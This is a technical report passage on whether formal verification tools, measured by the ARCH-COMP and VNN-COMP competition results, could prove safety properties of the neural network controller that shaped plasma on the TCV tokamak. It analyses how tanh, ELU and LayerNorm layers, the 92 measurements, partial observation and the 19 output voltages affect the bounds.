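Unknown plant parameters can make verification harder. Wei and colleagues note that the verifier may have to split the range of each unknown parameter as well as the ranges of the states, unless the parameter enters the equations in a simple way. For TCV, the unknown parameters would be the three plasma properties and the voltage offsets.

### The 2026 competition

The ARCH-COMP category for neural network control systems is the best public record of what set propagation can do. Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same 64-core server. The organisers of this friendly competition do not rank the tools.

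CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach, developed in Mexico, Uruguay and Denmark, uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses intervals and polytopes (sets with flat sides) and treats the network as if it acted continuously.

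That last choice changes the problem, because a controller that acts continuously behaves differently from one that holds each command for 0.05 seconds. On the single pendulum, this difference led immrax to find a violation where the other three tools proved the claim. For immrax on the attitude benchmark, the results table lists the claim as falsified, but the text describes a proof.

Several benchmarks are easy by now. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car has to keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes, and every tool proved this within about three seconds. The harder cases say more about the limits:

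| Benchmark | States | Hidden neurons | Control steps | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | Verified by CORA (33 s) and CROWN-Reach (58 min), unknown for JuliaReach |
| Airplane | 12 | Up to 1,000 | 20 | Falsified by three tools (2 to 7 s) |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | Verified by three tools (3 to 7 s) |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 30 | Verified by CROWN-Reach (2 min) and CORA (7 min) |
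| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | Up to 1,000 | 20 | Verified by CROWN-Reach (67 s) and JuliaReach (14 min), unknown for CORA |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Unknown for CORA and JuliaReach |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Up to 1,000 | 500 | Verified by CORA for a smaller starting region (4 min), unknown for CROWN-Reach |

The airplane has as many states as the quadrotor, but its result is little evidence of how large a loop can be verified. JuliaReach falsified the claim, which takes only one bad trajectory, and it found one within seven control steps.

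The quadrotor has to climb to a height of about one metre and stay there. Its position and velocity may each vary by ±0.4 at the start, but all its angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero, so the starting region has width in only six of the 12 directions. This makes the proof much easier. CROWN-Reach divided only four directions, cutting the region into $8 \times 8 \times 8 \times 2 = 1{,}024$ pieces. Cutting all 12 directions into eight would give 69 billion. CORA took about a hundredth as long as CROWN-Reach, so the number of states alone does not determine how long set propagation takes. JuliaReach could prove the claim only for a starting region 100 times narrower in each of the six directions.

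Spacecraft docking is the verification problem closest to the TCV controller. Its network, trained by reinforcement learning, has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 67,600 parameters, a quarter as many as the TCV actor. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. The plant is linear and has only four states, yet no tool has proved that the spacecraft obeys this limit from every state in the full starting region. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. This can't be the whole explanation, since CORA's computed set of reachable states grew uncontrollably over the 40 steps while simulated trajectories stayed well behaved. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting velocities was halved.

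**The cart-pole** benchmark has by far the most control steps. The controller must balance a pole on a moving cart and have both almost perfectly still after eight seconds. CORA's proof covers 2.6% of the original starting region's volume, because the region was reduced to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high control frequency loosens the bounds, a problem that would be far more severe at 10 kHz.

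**The navigation benchmark** compares two networks that steer a small robot to a goal without hitting an obstacle. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on individual states. The other was trained on whole sets of states, which makes its outputs vary less within each set. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. JuliaReach verified only the set-trained network. The TCV actor is closer to the ordinary network, because its training varied the plasma from run to run but never passed a whole set of states through the network. Retraining it to make verification easier could therefore help as much as a faster verification tool.

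### What changed since 2025

The 12 benchmarks and the server were the same in 2025 as in 2026, so the two years are easy to compare. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the four tools from 2026 and a fifth, NNV, from Vanderbilt University. NNV's absence in 2026 made little difference, since other tools had also settled every case it settled. On the single pendulum, for example, NNV had to cut the starting region into 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took less than one second.

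The set of proved, disproved and open cases hardly changed. The clearest progress was in JuliaReach, whose developers rewrote its Taylor-model software:

| Case | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach, double pendulum | 40 min | 14 min |
| JuliaReach, TORA (a cart on a spring) | 232 s | 66 s |
| CORA, quadrotor | 30 s | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach, quadrotor | 58 min | 58 min |
| CORA, cart-pole with smaller starting region | 241 s | 227 s |

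The 2024 results were similar, with one fewer case proved than in 2025. The methods may not have reached their limit, since a fixed set of small problems can't show progress on larger ones. All the networks have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, and Sasaki and colleagues call for benchmarks with larger networks and more complex plants. Until such benchmarks exist, the competition offers no evidence that the tools can handle a loop of TCV's size.

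### What the benchmarks leave out

TCV's network has to work from indirect measurements of a plasma that only a simulator describes. The benchmarks contain almost nothing like this.

The cruise-control network is the only one that does not receive the plant's full state. It receives its car's speed, the distance to the car ahead, the relative speed of the two cars and two settings, but not the cars' accelerations. This is a mild case of partial observation, because both accelerations start at exactly zero and the braking command of the car ahead is fixed. No benchmark adds noise to the network's measurements.

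All 12 plants also have explicit equations that fit on a page, and the tools rely on these equations. A Taylor model, for instance, requires their derivatives. Unlike the TCV simulator, none of the plants contains a numerical solver that has to find an equilibrium at each step.

Disturbances are rare too. The unicycle benchmark, a simple model of a car, includes an unknown error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as a constant with an unknown value, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the run. In the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations at each step. The tools fixed a rule for the choice in advance, such as always taking the middle value, so for the cases they verified, they did not prove the original claim, which covers every choice.

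### Limits in theory

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that the general question of whether a neural control loop can ever reach a given set of states is undecidable, even for trivial plants and for networks of fixed depth with three inputs and three outputs. No algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, even with faster computers and better bounds.

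The proof uses an idealised computer called a two-counter machine. It has a program and two counters, which it can raise, lower and compare with zero, and it can in principle carry out any computation. A ReLU network can calculate the machine's next state from its current one. If the plant only stores this state and returns it to the network, the loop runs the program. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches a certain state then amounts to deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible in general.

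The result does not rule out a proof for TCV. It applies to loops that may run forever and use numbers of unlimited size and precision, while a TCV claim covers 10,000 steps and bounded currents. It also rules out only a method that works for all loops, so a particular loop may still have an easy proof, as the thermostat does.

For a limited number of steps, the obstacle is computing time. Verifying a ReLU network on its own is NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues note. Every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case, because each ReLU neuron is either on or off and 192 neurons allow up to $2^{192}$ combinations. In a closed loop, the network acts again at every step, so the possible combinations multiply. Over-approximation avoids checking them one by one.

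### The largest proofs beside TCV

For each measure, the table compares TCV with the largest value reached in any of these proofs. The values come from different systems, so no single verified loop has all of them.

| | Largest verified case | TCV controller |
|---|---|---|
| Plant states, set propagation | 12 (quadrotor) | 19 coil currents, plus the vessel and plasma |
| Plant states, certificate | 8 (robot arm) | The same |
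| Network parameters | About 20,800 (TORA), or 67,600 with a reduced starting region (docking) | 266,280 |
| Network inputs | 12 (quadrotor) | 92 measurements, plus the targets |
| Commands per step | 4 (robot arm) | 19 |
| Control steps | 50 (quadrotor), or 500 with a reduced starting region (cart-pole) | 10,000 in one second |
| Commands per second | 20 (single pendulum), or 50 with a reduced starting region (cart-pole) | 10,000 |
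| What the network receives | The full state, or all but two accelerations (cruise control) | Noisy, indirect measurements |
| Plant model | Explicit equations | A simulator that solves for the plasma's equilibrium |

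## Can the tools handle the deployed network?

Open-loop verifiers have proved properties of networks hundreds of times the size of the deployed actor. But most verification research concerns ReLU neurons, and the actor contains tanh and ELU neurons and a layer that normalises 256 values together.

### The actor, layer by layer

Degrave and colleagues give the type and width of each layer and the total number of parameters, 266,280. They do not state the numbers of inputs and outputs, but the total allows an inference:

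| Layer | What it does | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Computes 256 weighted sums of the inputs | 226 × 256 + 256 = 58,112 |
| LayerNorm | Brings the 256 sums to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned gain and offset to each | 2 × 256 = 512 |
| tanh | Squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Three ELU layers | Each computes 256 weighted sums and bends them with the ELU function | 3 × 65,792 = 197,376 |
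| Linear | Computes a mean and a standard deviation for each action | 256 × 40 + 40 = 10,280 |
| Total | | 266,280 |

With $n$ inputs and $k$ outputs, the total number of parameters is $256(n+1) + 512 + 197{,}376 + 257k$. Every term except the last is a multiple of 256, and dividing 266,280 by 256 leaves a remainder of 40. So $k$ must be 40, because the next candidate, 296, would exceed that total. This leaves 226 inputs, assuming LayerNorm has the usual gain and offset for each value. With 266 inputs and one output, the same layout also gives the exact parameter counts of three feedforward critics that the team tried in training: 266,497 at a width of 256, 926,209 at 512 and 3,425,281 at 1,024.

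The network's 40 outputs are the means and standard deviations of 20 actions. TCV has only 19 coil circuits, and Degrave and colleagues do not explain the twentieth action. Anyone who wants to prove a property of the 19 coil voltages would first have to find out what the control system does with that action.

The machine uses only the means, and the team removed the standard deviation calculation before deployment. By the same arithmetic, this cuts 20 × 257 = 5,140 parameters and leaves 261,140.

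The paper calls the actor a "four-layer" network in one place and a network with three hidden layers in another. These descriptions agree if the four include the linear layer at the front and the three are only the ELU layers. The number of nonlinear operations matters more for verification. The actor has 256 tanh neurons and 768 ELU neurons, 1,024 in total, plus LayerNorm.

### Straight lines around tanh and ELU

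A verifier that propagates linear bounds encloses each curved function between two straight lines. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural feedback systems, describes these bounds as exact at linear layers and sound but inexact at nonlinearities. Any looseness in a bound on the actor therefore comes from tanh, ELU and LayerNorm.

Suppose the input of a tanh neuron lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Then

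$$0.443\,x + 0.240 \;\le\; \tanh x \;\le\; 0.443\,x + 0.320.$$

The lines are 0.08 apart, while tanh rises by 0.44 over the interval. If the input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the best pair of parallel lines is only about 0.003 apart. The gap shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so an interval one fifth as wide gives a gap about one twenty-fifth as large.

Around zero, tanh needs more care because it bends upward below zero and downward above it. A tangent at the middle of the interval would cross the curve, so the tool has to find a slope that works on both sides. Between −1 and 1, for example, $\tanh x$ stays within 0.06 of $0.81x$.

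ELU, the exponential linear unit, equals $x$ for positive $x$ and $e^x - 1$ for negative $x$. It never bends downward, so the straight line between the interval's endpoints is always an upper bound and every tangent is a lower bound. For an input between −1 and 1,

$$0.816\,x - 0.019 \;\le\; \mathrm{ELU}(x) \;\le\; 0.816\,x + 0.184.$$

The gap is 0.20. A ReLU neuron over the same interval has a gap of 0.5 with parallel lines because its corner at zero is sharper.

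ReLU also allows exact verification. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which applies verification to networks that encode data for transmission, notes that a ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation. A verifier can therefore split each neuron whose input could have either sign at zero and, given enough time, reach an exact answer. ELU stays curved for negative inputs however many times it is split, and tanh stays curved everywhere. For the actor, splitting can make the approximation error as small as one likes but never remove it, so a verifier could run forever on a claim that holds only by a very small margin.

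### LayerNorm

LayerNorm takes the 256 sums $z_1,\dots,z_{256}$ and computes

$$y_i = \frac{z_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{256}\sum_j z_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{256}\sum_j (z_j - \mu)^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each output depends on all 256 sums, so a verifier can't bound it by looking at one neuron at a time.

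*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper about proving findings on a network's inner workings, shows that no output can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in size, whatever the input, where $d$ is the number of values. The outputs add up to zero, so if one of them is $y_k$, the other $d-1$ add up to $-y_k$. The squares of those others add up to at least $y_k^2/(d-1)$, which is the total when they are all equal. The squares of all $d$ outputs add up to at most $d$, so $y_k^2 + y_k^2/(d-1) \le d$, which gives $y_k^2 \le d-1$. The constant $\varepsilon$ can only make the outputs smaller, so the limit still holds.

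For the actor the limit is $\sqrt{255} \approx 16$. This hardly helps, because a tanh follows, and tanh is already within 0.005 of 1 at an input of 3. Unless the learned gains are small, the limit implies little more than that the tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1.

A useful bound must track how the divisor varies with the values it divides. Suppose half of the 256 sums equal $s$ and the other half equal $-s$, where $s$ is uncertain. The standard deviation is then $s$, so every output is exactly 1 or −1 (ignoring $\varepsilon$), whatever $s$ is. A tool that uses plain intervals loses this link between the sums and their standard deviation. If $s$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, it bounds the mean between −0.1 and 0.1 and the standard deviation between 0.9 and 1.1. For an output whose true value is 1, it then computes a range from $(0.9-0.1)/1.1$ to $(1.1+0.1)/0.9$.

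Linear bounds do much better. LayerNorm consists of ordinary operations, and a tool can treat them one by one: 256 squares, a square root, a reciprocal and 256 products, together with sums that need no approximation. Enclosing the squares, the inverse square root and the products between linear functions of $s$ gives these ranges for the same output:

| Range of $s$ | True output | Plain intervals | Linear bounds |
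|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 1 | 0.73 to 1.33 | 0.98 to 1.05 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0.74 to 2.42 |

LayerNorm is not a serious obstacle when the range is narrow, but a wide range makes even the linear bounds poor, mainly because a reciprocal changes steeply when the divisor is small.

A purpose-built bound could be tighter than the step-by-step version. The standard deviation is a convex function of the 256 sums, so its tangent at any point is a valid lower bound everywhere:

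$$\sigma(z) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{256}\sum_i y_i^{c}\, z_i,$$

where $y^{c}$ is the normalised output at the centre of the region, calculated without $\varepsilon$. In the example this formula gives exactly $s$. It doesn't bound the standard deviation from above, which takes a separate argument.

LayerNorm also causes trouble for certificate methods, which rely on a limit to how steeply the closed loop can change. If the 256 sums are nearly equal, their standard deviation is close to zero, and the layer magnifies tiny differences between them, by a factor of up to 316 with the common choice of $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. A verifier would first have to show that the standard deviation stays well above zero on every measurement the region allows. Nothing in the 2022 training set-up guarantees this, though typical measurements probably produce sums that differ widely.

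### What open-loop verifiers have proved

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the best measure of how well tools verify networks on their own. Every tool must prove or disprove each open-loop claim within a time limit. The 2025 edition had 25 sets of benchmarks and capped the total time for each set at six hours (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition kept that cap and had 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

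Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues applied to control, came first in both years. Some of its 2026 results bear on the TCV actor:

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Disproved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (CORA) | Seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Distribution shift | ReLU and sigmoid neurons | 342,000 to 855,000 | 5 min | 64 | 8 | 0 |
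| VGG16 image classifier | Convolutions, ReLU and max pooling | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | Attention, softmax and batch normalisation | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Lyapunov stability | ReLU | 275 | About 30 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved every claim about VGG16, which has about 500 times as many parameters as the TCV actor, partly because some of those claims allow only a single pixel to vary. But it neither proved nor disproved 77 of 200 claims about vision transformers with a quarter as many parameters as the actor.

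The CORA classifiers are closest to the actor in shape, since they too are plain stacks of layers about 250 neurons wide. The tool proved 25 of the 53 claims that it did not disprove in the 30 seconds allowed. Two of the three methods used to train these networks are meant to make verification easier, and the actor had no such training. But the classifiers have 1,750 neurons to the actor's 1,024, and a verifier working on TCV could run for far longer than 30 seconds.

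Six tools settled all 72 claims about the distribution-shift network. This suggests that the tanh layer is manageable, because that network uses a sigmoid, which has the same S shape as tanh.

The Lyapunov benchmark is the closest in purpose to verifying the TCV controller. It merges a small ReLU network, trained to imitate a quadrotor moving in a plane, with the controller and the Lyapunov function, which turns a closed-loop claim into an open-loop claim about one larger network. Two tools settled all 80 cases. Two others, NNV and PyRAT, found some of the violations but proved none of the properties. The TCV actor alone has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as these merged networks, and a model of the plant would add more.

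A competition result is also weaker evidence than a checkable proof. Ladner and colleagues count at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for alpha-beta-CROWN. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported all 200 claims as proved, far more than any other tool. The benchmark contains hardly any false claims, so it could not have exposed a tool that reports claims as verified too readily. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a proof with each positive answer.

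### Which tools accept these layers

The overview of the 2026 benchmarks lists networks with ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, trigonometric and several other functions, but none with ELU or layer normalisation. The competition therefore doesn't show how well its tools handle the actor's layers. However, the developers of alpha-beta-CROWN say it accepts general computation graphs and a wide range of nonlinear functions, including tanh. Bright, another 2026 entrant, supports only ReLU.

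For the closed loop, Sasaki and colleagues name ReLU, sigmoid and tanh as examples of activation functions that CORA and CROWN-Reach can handle. Because these are only examples, it is unclear whether either tool accepts ELU or LayerNorm without modification. CROWN-Reach relies on the same bound-propagation library as alpha-beta-CROWN, which also accepts custom operators.

If a tool lacks ELU, one can rewrite it exactly with more common functions:

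$$\mathrm{ELU}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + e^{-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)} - 1.$$

Enclosing the two ReLUs and the exponential separately gives a looser bound. Between −1 and 1, the parallel lines are 0.89 apart, compared with 0.20 when ELU is enclosed directly. Adding a rule for ELU to the tool is better and takes only modest programming work. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, is an entire verifier that its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

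A tool can handle LayerNorm as the chain of squares, roots and products described above if it supports each step. The vision-transformer benchmark instead uses batch normalisation, which subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation once training is over. It is then just another linear layer and adds no difficulty for the verifier. Making the same change to the TCV actor would produce a different controller, which the team would have to retrain and test again.

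Any of these routes also involves a translation, because most verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX. The tool therefore checks a translated copy, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out. TCV runs compiled code whose rounding differs again. The ONNX standard doesn't formally define what its operators compute, and for LayerNorm, details such as the value of $\varepsilon$ have to match.

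### Getting hold of the weights

Verification requires the trained weights. The 2022 paper's data statement covers the experimental data, and its supplementary material includes the reward functions. Unless the weights are available elsewhere, an outside group would have to get them from DeepMind or EPFL, or train its own actor.

Verifying a newly trained actor could show how hard verification is for this architecture. The result would not apply to the controller that ran on TCV, because separate training runs produce different weights, and so different functions. Even with the original weights, the snowflake and high-elongation controllers would need separate proofs, because each experiment used its own network.

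### One evaluation is feasible, but a loop needs tight bounds

Existing tools can bound the actor's output for a single evaluation if the weights are available. Because of the tanh layer, even the crudest method gives finite limits on the voltages, but whether those limits are useful depends on the method.

Suppose, for illustration, that every weight in the ELU layers is 1/16 or −1/16, split equally for each neuron, and that there are no offsets. Weights are usually about this size when training of such a layer starts. Interval arithmetic then gives upper limits of 16, 136 and 1,096 for neurons in the first, second and third layers. The calculation assumes that all 256 neurons in a layer reach their worst values at once, which is impossible because each needs a different input.

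Tracking the length of the whole vector gives a tighter bound. The vector of 256 tanh outputs has length at most $\sqrt{256} = 16$. A matrix of random weights this size stretches a vector by a factor of about 2 at most, and ELU never lengthens it, so the outputs of the first two ELU layers have lengths of at most about 32 and 64. No neuron in the third layer can therefore exceed about 64, a seventeenth of the interval arithmetic bound. Linear bounds combined with splitting should improve on both methods. If each voltage does stay within its supply's range, proving this for the actor is a realistic goal.

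In a closed loop, the bound also has to be tight enough that the computed set doesn't grow from step to step. If the input of every neuron in one ELU layer varies over an interval of width $w$, the two lines around ELU are at most $w^2/8$ apart, so each neuron adds an error of up to $\pm w^2/16$. In the next layer, 256 such errors with the same illustrative weights of 1/16 can add up to $\pm w^2$. For $w = 0.1$, the added error is ±0.01, which is small compared with the ±0.05 variation in the inputs. For $w = 1$, it is ±1, twice the ±0.5 variation in the inputs.

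So narrow sets favour the verifier. If the controller shrinks the set by a fraction $\kappa$ of its width in each control step, while the bounds on the network add an error $c\,w^2$, the computed set does not grow as long as

$$c\,w^2 \le \kappa\, w, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w \le \kappa / c.$$

With $c = 2$, as in the example, and a controller that shrinks the set by 2% per step, the width must not exceed 0.01. At a width of 0.1, the bounds would add 0.02 per step while the controller removed only 0.002, so the computed set would grow even though the real one shrinks. The trained actor will have different values of $c$ and $\kappa$, which anyone with the weights could sensibly measure as a first experiment. Measurement noise limits how small the width can be, because it keeps the set from shrinking below a certain size.

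## Can they handle ninety measurements and nineteen voltages?

A bound on the actor's output is useful in a closed loop only if it covers the readings that can occur on TCV and few that cannot. None of the actor's 92 measurements directly shows the plasma's shape or position, which matters much more for a proof than the number of measurements.

### What the network receives

The 92 measurements are 34 fluxes, 38 local fields, 19 coil currents and the redundant difference between the two ohmic currents. If the control system computes this difference by subtracting one ohmic current from the other, the verifier should do the same. Otherwise it will include impossible cases, such as equal currents with a large difference.

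The other inputs are the targets. The largest group is 32 points on the plasma's boundary, whose radial and vertical coordinates make 64 numbers. According to Tracey and colleagues, the targets also include the plasma current, any X-points, the point that limits the plasma and, in some experiments, the elongation or triangularity. If the inferred total of 226 inputs is right, 134 of them are targets.

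Because the targets are a fixed table, a verifier knows their exact values at every step. If $y_k$ holds the measurements at step $k$, the first layer of the network computes

$$W_y\,y_k + W_r\,r_k + b \;=\; W_y\,y_k + b_k, \qquad b_k = W_r\,r_k + b.$$

The targets therefore only shift the layer's 256 offsets, and the verifier can calculate these shifts in advance. A certificate that covers moving targets needs only one extra variable, time, instead of 134, because Degrave and colleagues specify the targets at certain times and interpolate linearly between them. They also suggest that later versions could receive new targets during a shot, and a verifier could then no longer treat the targets as constants.

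### Ninety-two inputs are not too many

The number of measurements is no obstacle to bounding the network. In linear bound propagation, each extra input adds one column to the first matrix, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. Open-loop tools routinely verify image classifiers with hundreds or thousands of input pixels.

Splitting the input ranges, however, would not work, because halving each of the 92 ranges just once would produce $2^{92}$ pieces, about $5 \times 10^{27}$. A verifier can instead split individual neurons or the smaller set of physical quantities that make the readings vary. The second option requires a model of how the readings depend on the plasma.

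### The network never sees the plasma

The currents in the coils, the vessel wall and the plasma all contribute to the flux and field at each sensor. The network receives separate measurements of the 19 coil currents, but not of the vessel currents or of how current is distributed inside the plasma.

In their paper on the inverse Grad–Shafranov problem, Wang and colleagues express the readings as a function of the conductor currents and a few parameters that describe the plasma's pressure and current distribution. They call magnetic control by reinforcement learning a partially observable problem, meaning the controller must act without knowing the full state. Their network doesn't receive the vessel currents either, because the extra inputs would have made training impractical.

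A few physical quantities determine all the readings, so a verifier that treats the readings as independent will include combinations that can't occur. Observation is also partial, so different plasmas can produce the same readings, and the proof has to cover all of them. The plasma's resistance, for instance, doesn't affect the readings at a given moment, only how the plasma current changes afterwards.

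The actor can't detect such changes because it has no memory of earlier readings. The lack of memory also simplifies the proof, since the verifier has no internal controller state to track. Degrave and colleagues suggest that a recurrent actor, which has memory, might remove the steady errors seen on TCV. If its memory were as large as the critic's, the verifier would have to track 512 more numbers. The integrated error signals that Tracey and colleagues gave their later controllers also make verification harder, because each one adds a state to the loop.

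### Ten probes and three unknowns

A small linear example shows what happens when a verifier ignores the links between readings. Ten field probes sit at equal angles around a plasma, at 0°, 36°, 72° and so on. The state has three parts, each between −1 and 1 in suitable units: the change in the plasma's current ($x_1$), its vertical shift ($x_2$) and its horizontal shift ($x_3$). The probe at angle $\theta_i$ reads

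$$y_i = x_1 + x_2 \sin\theta_i + x_3 \cos\theta_i + d_i,$$

where the noise $d_i$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

The simplest way to describe the possible readings is a box that gives each probe its own range. Without noise, the probe at 0° reads $x_1 + x_3$ and the probe at 180° reads $x_1 - x_3$, so each can read anything from −2 to 2. The box allows both to read 2 at once, but this would require $x_1 = 2$, which is outside the allowed range. No plasma produces the readings at any of the box's 1,024 corners.

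Suppose the controller estimates the vertical shift as

$$\hat{x}_2 = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{10} y_i \sin\theta_i.$$

The contributions of $x_1$ and $x_3$ cancel, so without noise the estimate is exactly $x_2$. The noise adds an error of at most 0.12. Suppose also that without control the shift would grow by 20% per step, and that the controller subtracts 0.4 times its estimate. The next shift is then $1.2\,x_2 - 0.4\,\hat{x}_2$, and two ways of bounding it give very different results:

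| Method | Range of the estimate | Range of the shift after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Separate range for each probe | −2.97 to 2.97 | −2.39 to 2.39 |
| Readings written in terms of the state | −1.12 to 1.12 | −0.85 to 0.85 |

With separate ranges, the computed set more than doubles in one step, although the real shift shrinks. The extreme estimate of 2.97 requires all the probes above the midplane to read their highest values and all those below it their lowest. That would require the plasma current to be both high and low, and the plasma to be shifted both outward and inward, at the same time.

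Having more sensors than unknowns does not guarantee that the measurements determine every unknown. Suppose the plasma can also develop a ripple that adds $x_4 \sin 5\theta_i$ to each reading. The ten probes sit at multiples of 36°, where $\sin 5\theta$ is zero, so none of them detects the ripple. The controller's commands then can't depend on $x_4$, and if the ripple grows on its own, no controller using only these probes can stop it.

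### Putting the measurement map into the network

To keep the links between the readings, the verifier can write each reading in terms of the state before it bounds the network. For a linear measurement map, $y = Hx + d$, the first layer becomes

$$W_y\,(Hx + d) + b_k = (W_y H)\,x + W_y\,d + b_k.$$

This is still a linear layer, so the substitution adds no error. Its inputs are now the state and the noise, which in the example means three state variables and ten small noise terms in place of ten wide ranges. The noise terms stay independent because nothing links them.

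TCV's map from state to measurements is only partly linear. The coil-current readings are the state plus noise. The flux and field readings are also linear in the currents for a known current distribution inside the plasma. That distribution depends on the other currents through the Grad–Shafranov equation, which FGE solves numerically.

A verifier could replace such a curved map with a straight-line approximation and a guaranteed limit on the error, and treat the error as additional noise. A narrow set of plasmas would need little extra noise, because the error shrinks quickly as the set gets smaller. As a rough illustration, treat the plasma as a single wire 30 cm from a probe. If the wire moves 1 cm closer, the field rises by 3.45%, and the straight-line estimate is 3.33%. If it moves 3 cm closer, the field rises by 11.1% and the estimate is 10%, so the error is about ten times as large.

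For the real map, someone would have to prove an error limit for the equilibrium calculation itself. Comparing the approximation with many FGE runs would give a good estimate of the error but would not prove a limit.

### Tools that allow for imperfect sensing

Most closed-loop methods leave out the measurement map. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that the verification literature has focused on controllers that receive the exact state. *Closing the Loop*, for instance, formally defines the network's input as the state itself.

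Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) address imperfect sensing directly in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They combine the plant, controller, sensors and state estimator into a single system whose only remaining inputs are disturbances and estimation errors. They then calculate, on a grid of states, how close the system comes to failure if these inputs are as harmful as possible. This identifies the states from which the system is certainly safe.

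Their two case studies have three state variables each. In the first, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The calculation covers about a million grid points and takes at most two seconds on a graphics processor. The aircraft is provably safe if the estimation errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of the errors in a test set, but the same controller is unsafe with bounds that cover 99.7%.

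The second is a rover that moves around obstacles in the dark, so its position estimate becomes less accurate over time. With time as a fourth dimension, the grid has 100 million points. Bounding the rover's neural controller at every point with alpha-beta-CROWN took about 30 minutes, and the safety calculation took another 20 seconds. For a conventional controller on the same task, the calculation found many unsafe states that 10,000 random simulations from each state missed.

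Lin and colleagues also compared their grid method with the tool NNV on a simpler rover problem. NNV's unsafe regions were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large, and the gap grew with the length of the run. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took under half a minute on a graphics processor.

The grid makes this method impossible for TCV. With 100 points per direction, the 19 coil currents alone would need $10^{38}$ points. Lin and colleagues' treatment of the sensors also fits TCV poorly. They assume that the controller receives the true state plus a bounded error, and leave more general measurement maps to future work. The TCV actor receives no separate state estimate whose error one could bound, because training built the reconstruction into the network's weights.

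An observer produces such an estimate by running a model of the plant alongside the real one and correcting the model whenever its predicted measurements differ from the actual ones. In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to make this correction and certify them with a Lyapunov function. A standard solver found a certificate for a network with nine neurons in under a second, but found no solution at 128 neurons and failed at 576. Their method first trains the network to satisfy the Lyapunov condition at sample points, then adjusts it until the condition holds everywhere. It produced a certified network of 576 neurons in 895 seconds.

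Their largest system with a stated size is a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The certificate covers the estimation error, not the behaviour of a controller that uses the estimate. It also assumes the measurements are a fixed linear function of the state. On TCV, a certified observer could provide the error bound that methods like Lin and colleagues' need, but only for a new controller that works from state estimates.

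*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* addresses the lack of a formula linking the state to a camera image. It replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates an image from the state and a random input. This puts the closed loop in the usual form, where everything depends on the state, so existing tools apply. The proof holds for the real system only if the generated images cover the real ones.

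None of these methods accepts a measurement map like TCV's, in which the readings depend on the solution of an equilibrium equation. Partial observation is therefore an obstacle, unlike the number of inputs. A network verifier could treat the map as an additional layer if it had a formula that approximates the readings with a guaranteed error bound.

### Nineteen voltages

The network commands 19 circuits:

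- two ohmic circuits, which drive the plasma current
- eight poloidal field coils on the inner side of the ring and eight on the outer side, which mainly shape and position the plasma
- one circuit inside the vessel, with windings above and below the midplane, for fast vertical control

In the experiment with two plasmas, the team left the in-vessel circuit open, so a proof about that shot would involve only 18 active voltages.

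The 19 outputs add little to the computation needed to bound the network. To bound any output, a verifier must first bound the inputs of the 1,024 hidden neurons. It can reuse those bounds for every output, so the 19 outputs add only about 2% to the number of quantities it has to bound. The last layer is linear, so it adds no approximation error.

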